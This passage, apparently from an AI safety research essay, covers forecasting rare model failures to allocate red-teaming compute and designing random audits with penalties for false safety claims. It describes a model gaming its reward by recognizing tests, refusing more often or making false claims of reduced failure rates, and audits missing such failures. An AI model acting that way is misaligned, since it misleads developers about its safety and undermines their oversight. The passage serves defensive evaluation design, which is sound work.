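The experiment rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten target failures, increased evaluation awareness, or made the model refuse more harmless requests. These checks matter because a model could score better on Petri just by recognizing the test or refusing more often. But Petri supplied both the reward and the final score, so the result is weak evidence about rare failures in ordinary use.

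#### Using a forecast to divide a search budget

Forecasts can be useful for deciding where to search for failures, even if they are too inaccurate to show that a model is safe. Jones and colleagues tested this on red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They wanted to find the query with the highest elicitation probability using a fixed amount of compute, and could generate queries with either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

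They took 100 to 1,000 test queries from each model and fitted the same kind of line as in their deployment forecasts. The full budget was enough for 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku queries, and a Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query. In one case, the budget covered either 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet.

Across 223 settings, the forecast identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options' highest elicitation probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

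The evidence is modest because the overall improvement amounts to about 20 settings, and many settings differ only in test size, budget or price. The 79% is more encouraging because it comes from the cases where the choice matters most. Jones and colleagues also found that their forecasts were slightly too high on average, and more so when they extrapolated further. This could favor Haiku, which needs a longer extrapolation because it gets more queries for the same budget.

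A bad forecast directs compute to the wrong model, but the red team can still measure how dangerous the resulting queries are by sending them repeatedly. A reward based on those measurements would be much harder to exploit than one based on the forecast.

### Random audits

A developer could use a low-compute estimate or proxy for most claims and check a random sample of them with ordinary rollouts. If each audit takes a million rollouts and the developer checks 5% of claims, the audits average 50,000 rollouts per claim. With the imperfect judge from the earlier example, they would average about 55,000 rollouts and 60 human labels per claim.

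The penalties have to be large because most false claims go undetected. If a false claim earns 1 point and the researcher keeps that point even when caught, the penalty must exceed 20 points for lying to lose points on average. If the developer takes the point back, the penalty must exceed 19.

One way to set the penalties is to start with the cheap estimate and correct it whenever there is an audit. Let $C$ be the reduction in the failure rate according to the cheap estimate, $S$ the reduction that an audit would measure, and $a$ the probability of an audit. Let $A$ be 1 if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise. The reward is

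$$R = C + \frac{A}{a}(S-C).$$

Since $A$ averages $a$, the average reward equals the average of $S$, even if the estimate is badly wrong. So if the researcher can't predict the audits, it gains nothing on average by exploiting the estimate.

Suppose the researcher claims a 50% reduction and the change does nothing. With a 5% chance of an audit, the reward is 0.5 points 95% of the time and about −9.5 points the other 5%. The average is zero, but the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. An honest claim of a 50% reduction also gets a noisier reward. A full audit every time would give it a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, and random audits raise this to 0.32. (Both figures assume that the developer already knows the original failure rate of 1 in 10,000.)

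Reinforcement learning software often limits extreme rewards to keep training stable, which could remove the incentive to avoid false claims. If the software capped the penalty at −1, the false claim would earn 0.425 points on average. The average may also matter less than the single best result for the search-based researchers tested so far. There is a 36% chance that none of twenty false claims is audited, so the developer should always audit a change before adopting it.

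The audits also require too many rollouts when failures are very rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, each audit would need about 10 billion rollouts to achieve the same precision, or an average of 500 million per claim if 5% of claims are audited. The developer would have to rely on an estimate again, preferably one that uses a different method from the reward.

An audit can also make the same mistakes as the reward. If a model recognizes tests or produces failures that the judge can't identify, an audit with the same test environment and judge will miss the same failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, even without deliberate sabotage, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. Some audits should therefore use a different judge, human reviewers,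 or real traffic after release.
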